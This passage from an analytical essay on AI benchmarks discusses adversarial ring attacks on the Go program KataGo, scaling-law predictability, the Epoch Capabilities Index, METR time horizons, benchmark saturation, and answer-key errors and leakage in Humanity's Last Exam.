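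The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from recapturing. A reader of *Beyond the board*, a post about these results, suspected that some of the other attacks also exploited a different weakness, by delaying the disaster until it was too many moves ahead for the search to find. KataGo's developer replied that the attack with many capturable stones and the one on the transformer still relied on rings.

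The defenses made attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds of training also made the program worse at ordinary Go, and the undefended original beat it in 66% of games.

During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and each defender soon beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The defense still failed because the attacker could adapt to it afterward, as with CAPTCHAs. A small change in the ring's size or in the stones inside it makes little difference to a person, but training on one kind of ring didn't reliably protect the program against the next.

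### The weakness in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reported that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on a fixed set of 24 existing games from Wang and colleagues. The result is weak evidence that the mixed network would withstand an attacker trained against it, because KataGo's developers had also stopped the original attack and a new one then succeeded.

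KataGo itself began to use transformers in 2026. The first official release to support them came out on July 29, and they joined the main training run in late August. The developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but don't mention rings in their announcements. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against these networks. The earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason to doubt that the change of design is enough, although that program was much weaker and had no practice with ring positions.

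In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings of stones can differ in size, in the number and kind of liberties, and in how they interact with nearby groups, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

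In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than the best professionals. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the contest roughly even. Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### Why an average score can hide this

If large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, a program that loses every such game loses less than 0.1% of its games this way. Its rating would barely change, and a test of a few hundred ordinary games would probably miss the problem. But an opponent who can steer games toward a ring can win most of them by exploiting the same weakness.

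Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard than average strength. They call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and, without hindsight, consistently do substantially better. None of the defended Go programs met this standard, which resembles Chollet's criterion for AGI applied to a single activity.

The same thing has happened outside games, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Training the network against an automated attacker cut that attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker then found a different weak point. No ordinary person could do this network's job, so it isn't an example of a task people find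 easy.

### Renewed tests of language

People have run similar contests against language models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. People wrote examples to fool a model, and after each round the researchers trained a new model for people to try to fool. There were three rounds, each harder and more complex than the last.

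So people could still find failures after the models had trained on earlier ones. The result is limited because there were only three rounds, each aimed at the latest model. It doesn't show how long a finished round stayed hard for later models. The training also helped more broadly than it did in Go, since models trained on the new examples set records on several other tests of the same skill.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into a public website, beginning with four language tasks. Contributors try to write an example that a live model gets wrong but another person gets right. The second condition rules out questions that confuse everyone. *Dynatask* (2022) lists later projects on the site, including a collection of hateful messages that use emoji and a study of the benefits of collecting examples over multiple rounds.

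More recent tests suggest that a single round of questions may not challenge newer models for long, since they nearly saturated Humanity's First Exam on single attempts when it came out. New questions could still challenge models in mid-2026, as Wu, Xue and colleagues showed using requests with impossible premises.

The Go results are better evidence than the language tests that a particular weakness can last, because most of the new attacks still used rings. The language tests show that people can keep finding failures, but those failures may come from different weaknesses.

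Failures may also become harder to find as they become rarer. Contributors to Dynabench could look for them by hand, while the original attack on KataGo took more than 2,000 processor-days. Even if a test can be renewed, renewing it often could therefore become impractical.

### Is beating KataGo easy for people?

Beating KataGo was not easy for people before they learned how from a computer. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness earlier, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Pelrine is also much stronger than the average player. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at about sixth dan as an amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, and says readers probably couldn't repeat his wins.

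One commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found through a great deal of computation. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody says the computer won the game. The reply is fair about who won, but the commenter's point matters more for deciding what people find easy.

Some of the later attacks are harder for people to copy. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo when its search was limited to one visit. According to the site, the method is difficult for people to learn and requires more precision when the program searches further.

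Defending the ring is the part people find easy, although Wu says they too are sometimes fooled at first by groups that loop back on themselves. They usually understand the idea after a few examples, whereas KataGo has trained on a great many and, by Wu's account, still gets some cases wrong.

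## Does performance on a task family improve predictably with scale?

KataGo has become much stronger since 2022, but its developers still haven't fully fixed its weakness against rings. Similarly, the average ability of language models has risen fairly steadily, while scores on particular tests have stayed flat for years, jumped within months or even fallen. The evidence that progress is predictable is strongest for how well a model predicts text, weaker for its average over many tests, and weakest for its score on a single test.

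### From predicting text to passing tests

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over text the model wasn't trained on. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8 = 2.08. If that probability rises to 1/4, the loss falls to 1.39.

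Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) showed that loss falls reliably as developers increase model size, training data and compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho treat this as well established in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Loss probably falls so smoothly because it is an average over an enormous number of predictions of every kind, so a sudden improvement in one skill barely changes it.

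Two models with the same loss also tend to do about equally well on tests, even if one is larger and the other trained on more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds the condition that both must have trained on the same kind of data. But this doesn't show how scores on a particular test change as loss falls, and it covers only the initial training on text, not the later reasoning training that raised scores so much on SimpleBench.

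### How often a single test follows a simple trend

In the best case, a test score follows a formula such as *y* = *a*·exp(*c*·*x*) + *b*, where *x* measures how well the model predicts text. A researcher can fit the formula to small models and use it to predict a large model's score. Lourie and colleagues checked how often this works, using published results for 46 tasks. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough for this kind of prediction. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear trend, didn't change, or stayed flat and then shot up.

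The pattern could also depend on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another. The two experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Measuring it on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation.

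The 39% probably understates how much is predictable. Models that are too small for a task score at chance, so their results show no trend, but performance on the same task might improve smoothly among larger models. One of the two sets of models had at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, forecasters still have to predict when a flat score will start to rise.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

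In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They wrote that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence is a "mirage" that comes from the way researchers score the tests. Consider a task with ten steps, all of which have to be right. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds nine or ten points to a model's accuracy on a single step, and that errors are independent. The chance of completing the task is then the single-step accuracy to the tenth power:

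| Compute | One step right | All ten steps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90.4% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the two smallest models would probably both score zero. The ability would seem to appear suddenly in the last two rows, even though accuracy on single steps rose steadily. A researcher who had recorded that accuracy could have predicted the jump. Scores of 50%, 60% and 70% suggest 90% two rows later, and a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all ten right about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

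Many tests of tasks that people find easy give no partial credit. One wrong cell makes an ARC answer wrong, and a model has to give 16 right answers to pass a task family in Humanity's First Exam.

Scoring can't explain every jump in performance. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which rises with the problem's difficulty. This limit holds under any scoring method, but this is one artificial task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that finer scoring smooths some jumps and leaves others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, some copies may learn a skill while others don't. The average across copies can then rise gradually even though no single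 copy improved gradually.

 
The jump from GPT-4o to o3 on ARC-AGI-1 is poor evidence for either side, because o3 differed from GPT-4o in much more than size.

For a website that relies on a CAPTCHA, the dispute matters mainly because it affects how much warning the owner gets before bots can solve it. A bot that gets 80% of the steps right fails most ten-step puzzles, so the owner may not notice a problem until one more improvement lets the bot through.

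### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023, collected such tasks. For example, suppose a question redefines π as 462 and then asks for π's first digit. A very small model guesses. A medium-sized model has learned that π begins with 3, so it answers 3 and does worse than guessing. A larger model may follow the instruction and answer 4.

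On some tasks, scores fall and then rise as models get larger, which researchers call *U-shaped scaling*. *Small-Scale Experiments* lists it among the known patterns and credits a 2023 paper by Wei and others. It is a serious problem for forecasters, because anyone who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would wrongly predict that scores would keep falling.

More reasoning can also lower scores, though *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that this hardly ever happened on existing tests. Models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic however long they reasoned, and longer reasoning had little effect on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks that larger models do worse on. The researchers therefore built five main tasks of their own, on which longer reasoning made some models less accurate. The harm from longer reasoning apparently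 has a different cause from the harm from larger model size.

The researchers looked for such failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how often it does. The low ClockBench scores of reasoning models in 2025 may be another example, though those models were also trained differently from the standard versions.

### Average ability and the Epoch Capabilities Index

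Averages over many tests are much more regular. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and looked for the values that best fit this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score is close to zero when ability is far below that point and close to 100% when it is far above. The formula lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

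The best models' ability rose roughly linearly over time, and ability also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Because the calculation uses neither release dates nor compute figures, this is good evidence that the trends are real rather than artifacts of the method.

The formula also shows how long a test takes to go from hard to nearly solved. Rearranging it gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = *a*(*C* − *D*)

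The left side is the *log-odds* of the score. At 90% it is ln 9 = 2.197, and at 10% it is −2.197. The difference is 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/*a* points of ability. This amount doesn't depend on the test's difficulty, which only changes the ability level at which the rise happens.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes for two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

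| Benchmark | Slope | Points from 10% to 90% | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 20.9 | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 54.9 | 3.9 years | 9.2 years |

How steeply scores rise depends largely on how much the questions differ in difficulty. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. Models therefore go quite quickly from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. A test made by generating thousands of similar puzzles is likely to behave like this.

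The published figures for ARC-AGI match scores on the first version of the puzzles fairly well. They imply 3% for GPT-4o, which scored 5%, and 97% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5%. They imply 59% for o3, which scored 75.7%, but that score comes from a test in December 2024, and the index rates the version that OpenAI released in April 2025. Epoch AI fitted the curve to scores like these, so the comparisons are after the fact.

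### Where a single number falls short

Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Some of the errors were systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

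This matters for tasks that people find easy, many of which depend on vision. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. A developer could raise a model's index considerably by improving its mathematics and programming without making it any better at following a rope through a tangle.

The steady rise over time also comes partly from better algorithms, not just larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year on their original scale, out of a total of 0.55. Equivalently, the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year, though their estimates for different families of models ranged from no change to a fiftyfold drop.

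Going from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI takes 20.9 points, or about 0.88 units on the original scale. Ho and colleagues' average estimate is that each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute adds 0.168 of these units. By a rough calculation, a developer who changed nothing else would therefore need exp(0.88/0.168), or nearly 200 times as much compute. The lowest and highest of Ho and colleagues' three estimates give about 1,500 times and 80 times.

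### Did ARC-AGI-3 scores rise steadily?

If the formula held exactly for ARC-AGI-3, log-odds would rise in proportion to ability. The table uses scores on the standard harness. The index figures for the last three models come from Epoch AI's November 2026 reports, which put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Index | ARC-AGI-3 score | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
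| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.5% | −5.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.5% | −4.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 7.8% | −2.47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 30.2% | −0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 62.7% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 70.3% | 0.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 79% | 1.32 |

OpenAI's three models improved unevenly. Log-odds rose by 2.99 in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then by 0.34 in the ten or so weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra. The slowdown remains after allowing for ability, with log-odds rising by about 0.38 per index point at first and about 0.07 afterwards.

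The fit is better over all seven models. A straight line through them has a slope of about 0.32 and captures most of the rise, but it misses some individual scores badly. It predicts 8% for Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two are almost equal on the index.

The formula isn't ideal for this test, because an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the square of the model's efficiency as well as the percentage of questions it gets right. The slowdown after September may also be due more to the harness than to the models, since GPT-6 Astra already scored close to 100% with OpenAI's memory settings.

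A forecaster in June 2026 would have had much less evidence. Extending a line through the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and assuming that general ability stayed on trend, would have given a forecast of 24% for early September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Most of that error came from underestimating the model's general ability by less than four points on the index. With the correct index figure, the same line gives 59%, although getting so close from two scores below 2% was lucky.

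### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this idea to existing benchmarks in several fields:

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
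| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the leading group. This fits the other figures, because a hundredfold difference is between six and seven doublings, which take a little over two years at four months each. The same doublings would take 11 years at the pace of self-driving, so a domain's rate of improvement can matter more than how far behind it starts.

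METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But it warns that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. It had little data on domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether those would catch up or stagnate.

Time horizons are useful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR found that this held well for competitive programming but not for questions about videos, where the length of the video made little difference to the models' success.

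How long a task takes people can't be used to compare the difficulty of programming and visual tasks for AI. People took 34 seconds on average for an ActiveVision image, and in July 2026 the best model without tools got about one in ten right. By then, models had completed software tasks that take people several hours. METR (2026) says that time horizons, the lengths of tasks models can complete, differ between domains by orders of magnitude, so a long horizon in software doesn't imply that a model can do a task in another domain that takes people half a minute.

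### Predicting success from what a question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a method called ADeLe that rates each question on 18 scales instead of using a single number. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains.

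GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on scales from 0 to 5 or more, using a written description of each level. Its ratings agreed well with those of a group of five people. The researchers then ran each model on the questions and plotted how its success rate fell as the demands rose. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers predict a model's result on a new question by comparing the question's demands with the model's abilities.

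For example, a small DeepSeek reasoning model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, so the model should succeed, and it scored 90.5%. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, is also meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but its questions require levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the same model scored 13.3%.

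Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. How impressive that is depends on how often the model succeeds. If it gets 70% of questions right, always predicting success would be 70% accurate. Zhou and colleagues also report that ADeLe beat other prediction methods, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is the more useful result.

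The method also helps to separate the effects of model size from those of training models to reason at length. Abilities that depend on knowledge rose mainly with model size, while reasoning training improved logic, abstraction and, more surprisingly, social understanding. Forecasters would miss this difference if they treated all scaling as the same.

ADeLe is probably least reliable for tasks people find easy and machines find hard. Its scales come largely from human psychology, so counting the r's in "strawberry" or deciding whether to drive to a car wash should get low ratings on nearly all of them. ADeLe would then predict success for models that failed. The scale for unusual questions might catch some of these cases. The published version also covers only text, though Microsoft says researchers could extend it to images and robots.

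### How well past forecasts did

Forecasts of average ability have been fairly accurate, though mostly a little low. Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

Epoch AI's later trend used data from September 1, 2026, so later scores can test its predictions. The prediction for September 3 was 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8, and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The prediction for November 9 was about 168, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the very top of the range for that date.

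At 14 points a year, an error of six points means that Fable 5.2 arrived about five months earlier than forecast. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, the same error would mean an actual score of 78% instead of the forecast 50%. A forecast can therefore be roughly right about when models will pass a test and still be badly wrong about their score on a given date.

Time horizons show a similar pattern. METR's original study found a doubling time of seven months, possibly shortening to four in 2024. The best model in early 2025 had a horizon of 59 minutes. Nine months of growth from there would give about 2 hours 24 minutes at the slower rate and about 4 hours 40 minutes at the faster one. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after that model, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, close to the faster forecast.

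The measurements behind that trend were rough. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, which includes both forecasts. METR wrote in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

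Forecasters have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Horizons instead doubled about every 135 days, somewhat faster than the 185 days of 2024, but without a large jump. Holson underestimated household robots, which did his first set of chores about 15 months sooner than he expected.

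The pace may be changing again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is right and applies to other companies, the 18 months that the ARC-AGI slope implies would shrink to about nine.

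New tests are the hardest to forecast because nearly every model scores close to zero on them. A score of 0.5% shows that a test is hard for current models but gives almost no indication of whether it is 10 or 40 points out of reach. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests, which would make its forecast dates too late.

Forecasts may also be less reliable for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's November update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Grid puzzles, counting and most CAPTCHAs have checkable answers, so a trend from other checkable tests is a more reasonable guide to them than to work that depends on judgment.

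## How long benchmarks have lasted, and why some lasted longer

The first scores on a new test are a poor guide to when models will pass it, so the record of older tests may be more useful. Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench in 2021 partly because models were outgrowing fixed tests so quickly, and in 2022 Ott and colleagues mapped how AI benchmarks appear and saturate. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes a review of more than 50 benchmarks, most of which had stopped showing much progress. On ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

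### A count of 60 benchmarks

These earlier counts had no agreed rule for when a test is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed one and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. They compare the best score on a test with the fifth best. If the difference is small relative to the noise in the scores, the test no longer separates the leading models. Their index is

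S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / (standard error of the difference)

A value near 1 means that the leading models are indistinguishable, and Akhtar and colleagues call anything from 0.7 upward high saturation.

For example, the five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested on Humanity's First Exam scored between about 96% and 97.8% on single attempts. The usual standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), but Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root so that very large tests don't dominate the results. The exam has 544 questions, and √544 is 23.3. The standard error of the difference between the highest and lowest of the five scores is √((0.978 × 0.022 + 0.96 × 0.04)/23.3) = 0.051, so R is 0.36 and S is 0.88. On the stricter family measure, where the same models scored 80.5% to 92.4%, S is 0.48.

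With the true number of questions instead of the square root, S for single attempts falls from 0.88 to 0.05, which would count as low saturation. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two versions of the index and found that they ranked the benchmarks in much the same order but agreed on the category for only 18% of them. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the headline result that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which five models all scored about 30% would look saturated too.

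| Property of the test | Did it go with less saturation? |
| --- | --- |
| Being newer | Slightly: 42.9% of tests under two years old were saturated, and 54.5% of those over five |
| Having more questions | Yes |
| Expert authors | Probably |
| Hidden questions or answers | No clear difference |
| Free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No |
| Questions that don't follow a template | No |
| Several languages | Only because these tests were newer |

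The effect of age was not statistically significant, but the sample probably understates it. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and developers tend to stop reporting tests that every model passes, so old tests that saturated early were less likely to be included.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure causes tests to saturate, though they say their data can't establish the cause. General progress would produce the same pattern, because the formula linking ability to score implies that models that keep improving will eventually saturate any fixed test, even if nobody trains on it.

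Some of the benefit of having more questions comes from how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower S. The result on hidden answers is weak because only four of the 60 tests kept their answers private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 7% (0.52^4).

The evidence that expert-written tests last longer is suggestive, but the tests written by crowd workers were also older. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an expert-written test that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but by November 2026 the best models had scored over 95% on each of its first two versions.

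### How choosing failed questions can create a gap

Some tests also look harder at launch than they are. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 questions 20% of the time, at random. A tester runs the model once and makes a new test from the 200 questions it got wrong. The model's starting score on the new test is 0%, because the tester kept only the questions it missed. If the tester runs the same model again, it will get about 160 of them right, or 80%, without having improved.

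Now suppose that the model always fails 100 of the questions and fails each of the other 900 one time in nine. It still gets about 200 wrong on the first run, but only about half of these are too hard for it. When it tries those 200 again, it gets about 89 right, or 44%. If it had failed the same 200 questions every time, it would score 0% again. The first run gives about the same score in both cases, so anyone who selects questions by failure should run the same models again on the selected questions and report the second score as the starting point.

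Requiring several models to fail removes most of the luck. If six models each independently fail a question 20% of the time, all six will fail it only about once in 16,000 tries (0.2^6). Google's rule for Humanity's First Exam was far looser, requiring only one wrong answer out of 20.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a strict rule to select its 2,500 questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the questions, which are not meant to be easy for people. One asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. The exam is still a good case for studying selection by failure, because the paper reports both the filter and the scores of the models used for it.

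Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. If the question called for an exact answer, every model had to fail. If it was multiple choice, one model was allowed to get it right, since that might be a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human experts then reviewed those questions.

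The four main filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when Phan and colleagues ran them on the finished exam. So luck in the filtering accounts for at most about 8 points of the launch gap, compared with all of it in the first example above. Guessing probably explains some of those points, because about 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, and random guessing could get up to 4.8% of the whole exam right.

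Models not used in the filtering did about as badly. Grok 2 scored 3.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 6.6%, which suggests that the questions that passed the filter were hard for models in general.

A launch score of 8% is much lower than the models would have scored on expert questions in general, because the filter selected questions that models fail. Fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that passed the filter. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so this isn't a success rate, but the models evidently answered many expert questions correctly.

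Scores then rose quickly. The February 2026 figure below is from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and covers only questions without images. The next is from the *Humanity's Last Exam* entry in an online copy of Anthropic's model card, and the last is from Anthropic's launch results for Fable 5.1.

| When | Model | Score without tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
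| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% |

Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but it took a few months longer. They designed the exam to be the last of its kind. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the original as a legacy evaluation.

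### Wrong answer keys

Many of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or doubtful. The research organization FutureHouse put the figure at about 29% for chemistry and biology, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues then had several experts check questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question to which even one expert objected would have raised this to 25%. Their estimate for the whole public exam was 15.4%. The original reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

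Keeping only the questions that models fail makes such errors more common, because a model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong answer key counts as failing. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail 20% of the other 970. The filter keeps about 194 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%.

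Errors in a test's answer key also limit scores. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score only about 85%, and the test would saturate there.

Zhai and colleagues tried to repair the exam. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. On the questions without images, the corrections raised models' scores by about 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points where the question or answer had changed. Dividing the first gain by the second implies that about a quarter of these questions had such changes.

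Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, so faulty questions account for most of the gap between its original score and the 50% forecast. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because models helped propose the corrections. Although human experts made the final decisions, the new answers could still be biased toward answers that models tend to give.

Faulty questions may also have contributed to the slower rise after spring 2026, but this is hard to establish. Fable 5.1 scored 60% on HLE-Diamond, almost the same as on the original HLE. However, half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge, on which leading models score lower than on reasoning (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% on the knowledge half and 78% on the reasoning half). Cleaner questions could therefore have raised Fable 5.1's score while the less favorable mix of questions lowered it.

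### Leaked answers and training for the test

Once a test is public, its answers can end up in a model's training data, or the model can look them up. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions when it let Mythos Preview search the web during Humanity's Last Exam. Another Claude model then read the transcripts, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on such a site. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions for the exam. If a model did much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, that would suggest leakage or training too closely on the public set.

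Another remedy is to use material newer than the model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it also built a version labeled June–August 2026.

Leaks and faulty scoring can affect the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, OpenAI found that some checks rejected working solutions. According to Akhtar and colleagues, it also found that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had trained on the software projects in the test. So prior exposure inflated some models' scores, while the faulty checks kept every model from reaching 100%.

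Hiding the answers prevents leaks, but a developer can still train on new questions of the same type, such as WinoGrande's sentences or generated ARC puzzles.

Private tests are still worth having, because a high score on one is better evidence of real ability. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers.

### Is the usual kind of test finished?

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that a familiar way of designing tests no longer works. These tests use text-only questions that are easy to grade, that experts can answer within several hours, and that experts answer better than AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a typical example and is now saturated. Epoch AI advises test makers to give up at least one of these features.

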